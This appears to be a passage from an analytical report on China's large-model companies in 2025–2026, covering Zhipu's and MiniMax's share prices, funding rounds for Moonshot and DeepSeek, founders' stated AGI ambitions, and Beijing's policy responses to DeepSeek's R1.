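Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which let the public invest in large-model companies. MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day, 9 January. On 22 June Zhipu became the first Chinese large-model company worth more than HK$1 trillion, with a market value of HK$1.07 trillion (about $137 billion), according to the newspaper 每日经济新闻. That was more than a thousand times its 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan (about $100 million). It lost 4.7 billion yuan that year.

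Zhipu had released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, five days earlier, but the analyst Pan Helin gave the newspaper other reasons for the share price. He said few of Zhipu's shares were available to trade. The stock had also joined a major index and a scheme that lets mainland Chinese investors buy Hong Kong shares, so people bought it expecting others to buy later. By early September Zhipu's market value had fallen to $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

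A single model release can still move these share prices sharply. MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48 percent on 4 December after it released M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters (Caixin, *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%*, 2026). Investors' beliefs about AI's long-term future should not change that much in a day, so the rise more likely reflects hopes for MiniMax itself or short-term speculation.

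### Moonshot and DeepSeek in 2026

Private investors were by then paying far more than in 2024.

| Date | Company | Sum | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot | $500 million | $4.3 billion | IDG Capital, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Early 2026 | Moonshot | Over $700 million | $10 billion | Alibaba, Tencent, 5Y Capital, Gaorong |
| May 2026 | Moonshot | About $2 billion | Over $20 billion | Meituan, China Mobile, CPE |
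| June 2026 | DeepSeek | About 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About $52 billion | Liang Wenfeng, Tencent, CATL |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | Not announced |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek | About $15 billion | About $92 billion | Tencent, CATL, China Mobile |

Moonshot's valuation rose about eightfold in seven months. Its revenue was also growing. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that annualised revenue reached $300 million in June, when investors were discussing a valuation a hundred times as large. The July round followed the release of Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (ChinaTechNews, 2026; headline figure in Singapore dollars) says Moonshot had wanted to raise only $1 billion to $2 billion.

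Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff in December 2025 that the company was in no hurry to list, because it could raise more from private investors. *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (李, 2026) reports that he planned to use the new money to "more aggressively" buy AI chips to train K3. By early September Moonshot had applied to list in Hong Kong, where it hoped to raise $3 billion.

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also founded, paid for everything. On 17 April The Information reported that DeepSeek was talking to investors for the first time, at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Five days later Tencent and Alibaba were discussing a valuation of more than $20 billion, and by early May the figure was $45 billion or more.

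That month, Lazarus wrote that the state's Big Fund for chips was leading the round. When the round closed in June, most of the money had come from other investors. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Liang contributed 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. That leaves about 15 billion yuan for everybody else, including the national AI investment fund, which the Big Fund had helped set up.

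But the state fund got better terms than the other investors. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The state fund bought its shares directly and kept its votes, which gave the government some say in what DeepSeek does as well as a share of its profits.

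In October DeepSeek raised about $15 billion more, after increasing its target twice. The round was larger than PitchBook's total for all Chinese AI companies in either 2024 or 2025. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identified the investors from company records. Tencent and funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6 percent of the money. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, supplied about 7.7 percent, or more than $1 billion, which is more than Alibaba put into Moonshot in 2024. Car makers, a household appliance maker and several internet companies also took part. DeepSeek may list in Shanghai early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

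State money had become more common. PitchBook counts fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018, and more than 140 in 2025. But a count of deals doesn't show who invested the most. Lazarus also overstates the government's role by describing Moonshot's round of early 2026 as government-funded. The investors 李 names are internet companies, venture capital firms and a maker of medical devices.

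### What investors said moved them

OpenAI's success is the clearest motive for investing in 2023. Wang Huiwen set out to build a Chinese OpenAI about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Zhipu and MiniMax already existed, so a few investors had been interested in large models earlier, but the sums became large only after ChatGPT's release. The Politburo had not yet mentioned general AI when Wang began, so it can't have prompted him. Its support may have encouraged later investors by making a crackdown on these companies seem less likely.

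State bankers gave political reasons. At the launch of the Bank of China's programme, the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". Officials from the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry attended. Because the state owns the bank, his speech is better evidence of what the government wanted to hear than of what he thought about AI.

Fear of missing out would explain much of what happened in 2026, though few investors admit to it. Investors agreed to pay more than four times as much for DeepSeek in early May as in mid-April, and most accepted a five-year wait and no voting rights. The wait would have put off anyone hoping for the quick profit that Liang had complained about. Accepting it is also consistent with believing that DeepSeek would be worth far more in 2031.

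Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made the plainest statement about AGI in early 2025, when he called it the company's "ultimate goal". He reasoned that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry. Safety advocates also argue that AI could do most human work, but Wu could have taken the idea from OpenAI, which has defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work since 2018. He presented AGI as a market to win and did not mention any danger in the remarks ChinaTalk quotes.

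## Chinese founders who say they are building AGI

Like Eddie Wu, the founders of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have all named AGI as their company's goal. Such a statement is easy to make and can help a start-up attract ambitious researchers and raise money. It is more believable when the company gives something up for that goal, for example by doing research that leads to no product, spending heavily long before it has revenue, or turning down business.

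### Liang Wenfeng's interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang gave his first public interview in May 2023, the month he named his new company DeepSeek. "We're going to do AGI," he told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. He thought large language models were probably a necessary step, because human thinking may consist of putting things into language. He planned no applications, and said that if he had to find a commercial reason for the research, he probably couldn't.

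Liang had already spent a lot on it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which put about 200 million yuan into a computer with 1,100 graphics chips and, in 2021, about 1 billion yuan (about $155 million) into another with roughly 10,000 A100s. He told Yu that a few chips would have been enough for trading alone. Outsiders can't check how the fund used the rest. People who knew Liang at the time thought the project was a hobby. One business partner, quoted in Fortune (2025), remembered a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips and couldn't explain why.

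By July 2024 DeepSeek was one of seven prominent large-model start-ups in China, and the only one without a consumer app. "Our destination is AGI," Liang said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He thought it might take two, five or ten years. He was not raising money, so he had little to gain from impressing investors. Going without an app was less of a sacrifice than it looked, because DeepSeek made a modest profit by selling access to its models, and Liang believed that hard problems attracted the best researchers. But DeepSeek still put research ahead of quick profits in the month after R1 made it famous, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025), even though this now meant giving up more money.

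### The leaked investor meeting of May 2026

In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors online for four hours, and in July a supposed transcript spread across the Chinese internet. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not verify it, and DeepSeek did not immediately comment. There are still good reasons to believe that Liang told the investors he was committed to AGI. In June, before the leak, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, by Jiang and Chen, cited a source who said he had told them so repeatedly. DeepSeek also paused its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments.

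Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* translates some of the questions and answers. Liang said that DeepSeek's next model should first of all help the company build the one after it faster, which he called the fastest route to AGI. He said the main obstacle was continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends, and that nobody had found a method that worked. He expected AGI to arrive gradually, with progress speeding up as AI did more of the research. If progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models.

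These remarks are weaker evidence that Liang is sincere than the earlier interviews, because this time he was asking investors for money. But he was also putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own, and he told the investors things they may not have wanted to hear. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he said DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products the year before and had chosen not to improve many of its products.

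ChinaTalk also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Liang presented AI that helps to build its own successors as a way to save labour, though it is one of the developments Western safety advocates fear most. Investors had come to hear about returns, so his silence doesn't show that he had never considered the danger. But DeepSeek's mission statement, which is about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, doesn't mention safety either.

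### Tang Jie and Zhipu

Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu in 2019 with technology from the university. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, he said that in 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, but dropped both for large models (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). The laboratory gave up this successful work a year before GPT-3 made large models look promising. But Tang was looking back after a success, and may have remembered the decision as bolder than it was.

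His plans for AGI appear in 大模型时代的认知智能 ("Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models"), slides from about August 2023. He wanted to match OpenAI within a year, produce original research within three, have people and AI working together within five, and reach AGI within ten. He hoped that by then machines would make scientific discoveries and have a rudimentary consciousness.

Zhipu has turned down less business than DeepSeek, and it has many government customers. In July 2026 Tang told staff that a new "Touch High" plan would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Zhipu's market value had recently passed HK$1 trillion, which made it unusually easy for the company to afford such a plan. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has been more cautious than Tang. He told Reuters (2025) that superintelligence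 might exist by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects.

### Yang Zhilin, Yan Junjie and Eddie Wu

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk. In March 2024 he said that AI was about changing the world over ten or twenty years, not finding a product that sells in the next one or two (Tech Buzz China, 2026). Moonshot had raised over $1 billion the month before, so it had the money to wait.

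In *Interviews with Moonshot AI’s CEO, Yang Zhilin*, Yang was also confident that within a year he could train models with 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed. K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴, judging by its published size and training data. Yang evidently meant to spend heavily on AGI, but he was far too optimistic about how soon he could.

Yan Junjie started MiniMax in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. Many of his early colleagues came from the circle around SenseTime, the facial recognition company. According to Turing Post, people in Chinese AI met the idea of an AGI that could handle several kinds of data with disbelief, so Yan had little to gain in 2021 from adopting it as a goal. He has compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat in the 1930s. MiniMax develops products as well as doing research,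 and by January 2026 it had served more than 212 million users, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. It was also spending more than it earned, and in May 2026 a reporter asked Yan when it would make a profit (China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026)).

Wu went further in September 2025, when he presented a "roadmap to artificial superintelligence". In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, the researcher Afra Wang said such talk was new among China's biggest technology companies. It also suits Alibaba's cloud business, because anyone who believes Wu's forecast will expect to need more servers. Alibaba is spending heavily on data centres, but Lin Junyang, then technical lead of its Qwen models, said at the January 2026 summit that meeting delivery requirements used up the vast majority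 of his team's computing power. He thought OpenAI and other American companies put far more of theirs into next-generation research.

### Zhu Songchun's institute

Like these founders, Zhu Songchun wants to build AGI, but he thinks large models are the wrong way to do it. He taught for many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to China in 2020 to lead the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

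Zhu compares large models to parrots, which repeat what they have heard often enough, and would rather build a crow. A crow can learn to drop a nut on a road, let a car crack it, and wait for the traffic to stop before eating it, without needing millions of examples. His slogan is "small data, big task". In January 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated child who moves around a virtual home and gives herself jobs, such as wiping up spilled milk. Zhu wants an AGI to have values that lead it to choose its own tasks.

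The institute does research with no obvious product, but the state pays for much of it. The institute has not produced anything as widely useful as ChatGPT or R1.

In an essay quoted by Thompson, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to need experience of the physical world, whereas Silicon Valley expects software to improve itself. Zhu fits this pattern, but Liang told investors that models of the physical world were irrelevant to higher intelligence and that self-improving AI could solve robotics later.

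### Robin Li and Kai-Fu Lee

Some Chinese company leaders doubt that AGI is near or decline to pay for it. Baidu's Robin Li, who in 2015 had asked the state for an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, has said that today's most powerful AI "is far from AGI" and that nobody knows how to get there, according to ChinaTalk. Li runs a company that develops large models, but he also had a commercial reason to say this, because customers who don't expect AGI soon have more reason to buy the applications Baidu sells now.

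Unlike the founders who kept training the largest models, Kai-Fu Lee pulled 01.AI back because he thought only the biggest companies could afford to train them. His reason was cost, so he may believe in AGI as much as he ever did. The other founders could have respectably stopped for the same reason, which makes their continued spending stronger evidence of what they believe.

### Where the founders got the idea

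| Founder | Influences he names | Training and earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | AlexNet, GPT-3, AlphaGo | Zhejiang University |
| Tang Jie | OpenAI's models, cognitive psychology, a Pentagon research programme | Tsinghua University |
| Yang Zhilin | Scaling, the finding that models improve predictably with size, data and computing power | Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon, Google Brain, Meta |
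| Yan Junjie | Geoffrey Hinton, AlexNet, AlphaGo | A doctorate in China |
| Zhu Songchun | The vision scientist David Marr | Harvard, University of California, Los Angeles |

AlexNet is the image-recognition program that Hinton and two students built in 2012. Liang told Yu that AlexNet had been the real shock for insiders, as ChatGPT later was for everybody else. Yan also mentioned AlexNet, together with AlphaGo, in a speech to a Shanghai conference (MiniMax, 2025). He was crediting Hinton's research on AlexNet, not the warnings Hinton began to give in 2023.

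Studying in the United States clearly helped Yang and Zhu, but it wasn't necessary. Liang never studied abroad, and he was already convinced as a student in Zhejiang that AI would change the world. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction had deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. None of these Chinese founders names a novel in the interviews and speeches discussed here. According to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, Yang named his company after Pink Floyd's album *The Dark Side of the Moon*. He compared AGI to the side of the moon that people can't see.

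OpenAI influenced nearly all of them. Liang said GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that AI needed enormous computing power. He owned about 1,000 chips before GPT-3 and about 10,000 a year after it. He began hiring for his new company in late 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. Through OpenAI, Western safety advocates had some indirect influence on Liang's spending, but not on his original interest in AI, and their warnings did not reach him.

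### Tang Jie's "superalignment"

The clearest trace of Western safety research is the word "superalignment", which OpenAI used in July 2023 as the name of a new team. OpenAI asked the team to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. On 9 May 2024 Tang gave a talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One of his slides, in *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* (Tang, 2024), has the heading "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment". He is very unlikely to have coined the word independently.

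But Tang had borrowed most of OpenAI's other ideas too. His slides pair the two companies' products, with ChatGLM beside ChatGPT, CogView beside the image generator DALL·E, and CodeGeeX beside the programming model Codex. Superalignment may just have been the next item to match. In his 2023 slides, he had used the Chinese word for alignment, *duiqi* (对齐), to mean catching up with OpenAI, though he also used it to mean making a model follow its user's intentions.

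OpenAI broke up its superalignment team about a week after Tang's talk. If Tang had only been copying OpenAI, he could have dropped the subject then. But his letter of July 2026 listed "extreme safety governance" among his four technical priorities, according to TechNode, and singled out research into how models reach their decisions. Listing a priority commits him to little, and the letter as reported includes no budget for it. Still, keeping it on his list for two years suggests that he took the problem seriously. He had been working on large models since 2019, so his ambition can't have come from the warning.

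Yang seems to have heard the warnings and rejected them. At the January 2026 summit he quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, about why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that abandoning it would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Yang's use of this argument suggests that some people around him were afraid. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute described a more practical attitude to Thompson, saying that Chinese companies expect American ones to do the difficult work on alignment and security, and plan to benefit from the results.

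### Founders and the state

Zhu is the person most likely to have brought the idea of AGI to the state. In March 2023, as a member of the same advisory body Robin Li had belonged to, he proposed that China treat general AI as it had once treated "two bombs, one satellite", its early nuclear and space programme. About seven weeks later the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term in his institute's name. But the advisory body has more than 2,000 members, and by then people across China were talking about ChatGPT. His proposal may have helped officials choose the term, but he may also have had no influence.

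There is clearer evidence that founders took language from the state. In his 2023 slides Tang called for fully independent intellectual property, uses of AI in national security and ideology, and a Chinese voice in the development of AGI. His company sells to government customers, who expect such phrases. Yan referred to the Long March, a story the Communist Party often tells about its own history. Even Liang, in the leaked transcript, said that DeepSeek proceeded by "seeking truth from facts", a party slogan. These phrases could have made AGI sound more patriotic, but they don't explain why the founders wanted it.

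Liang is a useful test because he stated his aim long before officials publicly noticed him. The dates make it unlikely that High-Flyer, under pressure from regulators, turned to AGI to fit the state's growing interest in advanced AI, as another article in Fortune (2025) suggests. High-Flyer announced the project on 11 April 2023, 17 days before the Politburo mentioned general AI and on the same day that the CAC published its harsh draft rules. Liang had bought most of his chips two years earlier. He could have known that Beijing's city government wanted a rival to ChatGPT, and that may have made the announcement easier, but he didn't need officials to give him the idea.

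There is also no sign that Liang gave it to them in 2023. He had not yet given an interview when the Politburo met, and he kept an extremely low profile until he spoke at Premier Li Qiang's symposium in January 2025, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*. State media have since reported his ambition. CGTN (2025), the state's international broadcaster, mentioned AGI in its profile of him a week after the symposium. In July 2026 the state-owned outlet Yicai reported that he put AGI ahead of profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The government evidently did not object to the public hearing about a private company's plan to build AGI.

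## How the state responded to DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, a form of the trial-and-reward learning that had helped AlphaGo. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 model at a fraction of the cost, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025), and anyone could download it. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that DeepSeek's free chatbot then set off a worldwide fall in technology shares.

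R1 surprised Washington because the United States had spent more than two years restricting the chips Chinese companies could buy. China's leaders also had reason to be surprised, because DeepSeek was an offshoot of a hedge fund and the science ministry had not included it in the "national team" of AI companies it chose after the 2017 plan. Singer and Sheehan describe them as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success".

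Shepparton News reports that people have called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for China, though this time China caused the shock. Chinese leaders did more about AI in the following eighteen months, which suggests that they didn't care about it only when foreigners pulled ahead. Much of this activity, however, had started before R1.

| Date | Official step | Grade of attention to AI | What existed before R1 |
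|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Liang Wenfeng attends the premier's symposium | None | A yearly consultation |
| February 2025 | Liang attends Xi's symposium on private business | None | A similar meeting in 2018 |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Top leader's own words | A session on AI in 2018 |
| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | Dedicated plan | The AI Plus slogan, from March 2024 |
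| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Mention | Mentions in the two previous plans |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Top leader's own words | A yearly conference |

### Liang Wenfeng's two meetings

Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released R1. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) explains that Li had gathered experts and entrepreneurs to comment on his draft annual report to the legislature. Officials must have chosen the guests beforehand, so R1's fame can't be why they invited Liang. They had probably noticed V3, which DeepSeek had released in late December. ChinaTalk writes that DeepSeek had "flown under the radar domestically" until then, but somebody close to the premier was evidently following the company before most of the world had heard of it.

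The meeting was not about AI. Guests also came from education, culture, health and sport, according to the state broadcaster's account, quoted by Geopolitechs. A year later, Li invited another AI founder, MiniMax's Yan Junjie. Yan was only the second guest from an AI company, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

Xi held his own meeting with private entrepreneurs in the Great Hall of the People on 17 February 2025. He shook Liang's hand, and Liang sat in the front row. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* shows that the founders of Alibaba and Tencent and the head of a dairy company also sat in that row. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Chuanfu of the electric car maker BYD had the seats of honour, directly opposite Xi.

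Liang did not speak at the meeting. According to China Daily (2025), the six entrepreneurs who spoke were the heads of Huawei, BYD, the phone and car maker Xiaomi, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree, and the farming group New Hope. Five of the six companies sell hardware, and none is known mainly for large models. Baidu's Robin Li, who had asked the state for a "China Brain" ten years earlier, was not seen there, and Baidu's shares fell by more than 8 percent.

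In 2018 Xi had met a more varied group of entrepreneurs, many from smaller companies. Analysts quoted in StratNews Global's *Xi Mobilizes Top Tech Firms For Economic Growth Amid U.S. Tensions* (2025) thought the new guest list showed that Xi wanted private companies to make China less dependent on foreign technology. Huawei and BYD had been doing that for years. DeepSeek's success probably explains why Liang was there, but the meeting would have made as much sense without him. Xi's reported remarks were about private business, so they don't count as a statement by him on AI.

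### Public money and local adoption

The largest public funds for AI came too early to be a response to R1. The national AI investment fund and the Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme both date from January 2025, and such funds take more than a few days to arrange. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes other support that began well before R1, such as the government's effort since 2022 to move data centres to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. Yu sums up the approach with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". DeepSeek received no known state investment until the national AI fund bought shares in 2026, seventeen months after R1.

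Local governments and state-owned companies reacted much faster. Singer and Sheehan report that both rushed to use DeepSeek's models, although many of them were deep in debt. Officials used the models to help search for missing people, and doctors used them to draw up treatment plans. Liaoning province set a target of growing its AI industry to 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027.

Singer and Sheehan compare this to the rush that followed the 2017 plan, when officials also wanted to show Beijing that they had understood its priorities. Free models made this cheaper because a province could build its own services without training a model from scratch. Alibaba was already giving away good models in 2024, but R1 may have mattered more because it was famous, and a local official who adopted it could expect superiors to notice.

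### The Politburo study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI in six and a half years. ChinaTalk attributes the timing to DeepSeek. A session takes months to prepare, so party staff who began in January would have finished in April.

The timing of the 2025 session also fits a slower response to ChatGPT. The 2018 session took place about two and a half years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the 2025 session slightly less than two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. ChinaTalk suggests that this may be how long the party's system takes to respond, but two cases are too few to show that. Staff could also have begun preparing because of ChatGPT and then hurried because of DeepSeek.

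The choice of lecturer gives little reason to think the session was about DeepSeek. Zheng Nanning, of Xi'an Jiaotong University, specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition and has also worked on robots. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, calls him "an old-school machine learning researcher" and points out that the official report on the session doesn't mention large models, generative AI or AGI. Party staff could easily have found someone who builds large models if they had wanted to celebrate R1.

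According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told members that China must be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". He wanted the country to concentrate on core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software, build AI systems it could control from the hardware up, and use AI to speed up scientific research. He had made many of the same points in 2018, but this time he named chips and put more emphasis on practical uses.

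Xi's remarks about danger were newer. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, told DigiChina that the leadership had never called AI's risks "unprecedented" before. The official report has a whole paragraph on safety, while such reports usually have only a sentence or two. But Xi didn't name a particular technology or disaster, so he could have meant anything from fraud to machines that escape control.

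Specialists disagreed about how much the session changed. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought it showed that DeepSeek's success had not changed China's strategy. Paul Triolo saw the session as a response to American chip controls and to the threat of falling behind, which Chinese leaders probably regarded as existential. The text fits Loke's view better, since little in it would have been out of place before R1. Xi had already given AI the highest level of attention in 2018, so DeepSeek could at most have helped renew that attention.

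### The AI Plus opinions of August 2025

The State Council issued a detailed plan for AI Plus on 26 August 2025, almost eighteen months after the premier first called for the policy. In 2015, it had issued the Internet Plus opinions four months after the premier first called for them. The delay suggests that AI Plus was not especially urgent in 2024. DeepSeek may have given officials a reason to finish the plan, though they took seven months after R1's release to do so.

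In its opinions, the State Council (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets these goals:

- **By 2027**, more than 70 percent penetration of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users).
- **By 2030**, more than 90 percent, with AI a major source of economic growth.
- **By 2035**, a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

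The State Council doesn't say what the percentages are percentages of. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy, but the State Council's text refers only to devices and agents. The goal would be fairly easy to meet if a phone with a built-in assistant counts. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that by August 2026 China had more than 600 million users of generative AI, about 43 percent of the population, and that over 30 percent of its larger manufacturers had adopted AI. Neither of these official figures measures quite what the State Council asked for.

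Most of the State Council's opinions are about using AI. It wanted farm drones, virtual teachers, health assistants and AI companions for the elderly. It told officials to direct AI towards dangerous jobs and those short of workers, and to favour innovation that creates employment. One short item covers the models themselves, and there the State Council supports research into several approaches without picking one. It promised financial support and "patient capital", meaning money from investors willing to wait for a return, but gave no sum.

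The section most likely to show DeepSeek's influence is the one on open source, the practice of letting anyone download and modify a program or model. The State Council encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work, and wanted China to have open-source projects with international influence. R1 had just shown how much influence a free model could have. But open source was already one of the principles of the 2017 plan, so at most DeepSeek made an existing principle more attractive.

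Within four months of the study session, the State Council also repeated Xi's call there for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in a government plan. The ministries then began to write their own plans. MIIT, for example, set a goal of 1,000 companies to serve as models for using AI in manufacturing. AI Plus is a dedicated plan, the second grade of attention. AI had first reached that grade in 2016 as part of an internet policy, and it now had a policy named after it.

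### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, on 12 March 2026. The draft mentioned AI 52 times, up from 11 in the previous plan, according to The Star, and made AI Plus a top national priority. MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that AI was the most frequent of the plan's main policy terms, ahead of "high-quality development", one of Xi's favourite phrases. Janes, a defence publisher, says the plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI.

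Counting mentions of AI can overstate its priority, because a drafter can add "AI" to a sentence about hospitals or ports without adding any funding. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", considering that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 best large language models in one ranking that month. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses the government's promise of "extraordinary measures", though the promise also covers quantum technology and other fields. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the leadership wanted AI in far more places than before and wanted it to spread in an orderly way.

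The plan was also the first Five-Year Plan to cover AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

This counts as only a mention on the five-grade scale, which shows a weakness in the scale. A mention in a Five-Year Plan can affect budgets and careers across the whole government, so it may matter more than a ministry's dedicated plan. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to DeepSeek, because several other Chinese companies had released strong models by March 2026 and the leadership had been promoting AI Plus for two years.

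### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended in person, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). He had given most of his earlier speeches on AI to closed Politburo sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of them, but the government published the full text of this one.

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" In his 2014 speech about robots, he had treated such machines mainly as a market to win. He now said that AI must remain "always under human control". He again called for the monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems he had first asked for at the 2025 study session.

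He was still enthusiastic about the economic benefits. He said China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). The 2017 plan had set that figure as the 2030 target for the core AI industry, so China may have met the target four years early, though officials may be counting different companies under the new name. He also supported open source and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

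Xi's strongest words on danger came near the end. In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent *shikong* (失控), or loss of control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. He had used similar language about future technologies in general at another Politburo study session in January. She doubts that he meant quite what AI safety researchers mean by the term.

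Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group connects the new tone to China's success. She told DigiChina that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem while their own models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, DeepSeek indirectly made the leadership more attentive to risk, because R1 was the first widely recognised sign that China was catching up. Lu also notes that Chinese leaders now have more reason to reassure foreign governments and customers. Xi's speech doesn't show whether concern about safety or the need to reassure others mattered more.

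Moonshot announced its powerful Kimi K3 model at about the same time as the conference. Eighteen months after R1, a woman at the company's stand told Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, "This is the next DeepSeek moment!"

The Shanghai conference also marked the start of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. This international body has no power over Chinese ministries, so it doesn't count as the fourth grade, a body with authority. None of the official steps after R1 created such a body for AI. The NDRC was already responsible for coordinating AI policy, and apparently it still is.

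### Controls on DeepSeek's staff and investors

The state also began to guard DeepSeek. Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* reports that the company's executives had stopped some researchers from travelling abroad freely. The government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had begun screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. Singer and Sheehan write that some employees handed in their passports because they knew things the authorities might treat as state secrets, and that provincial officials told headhunters to leave DeepSeek's staff alone.

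All of this comes from unnamed sources. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says it is unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the travel limits. The investor screening is better evidence of state attention because the reports attribute it directly to the provincial government.

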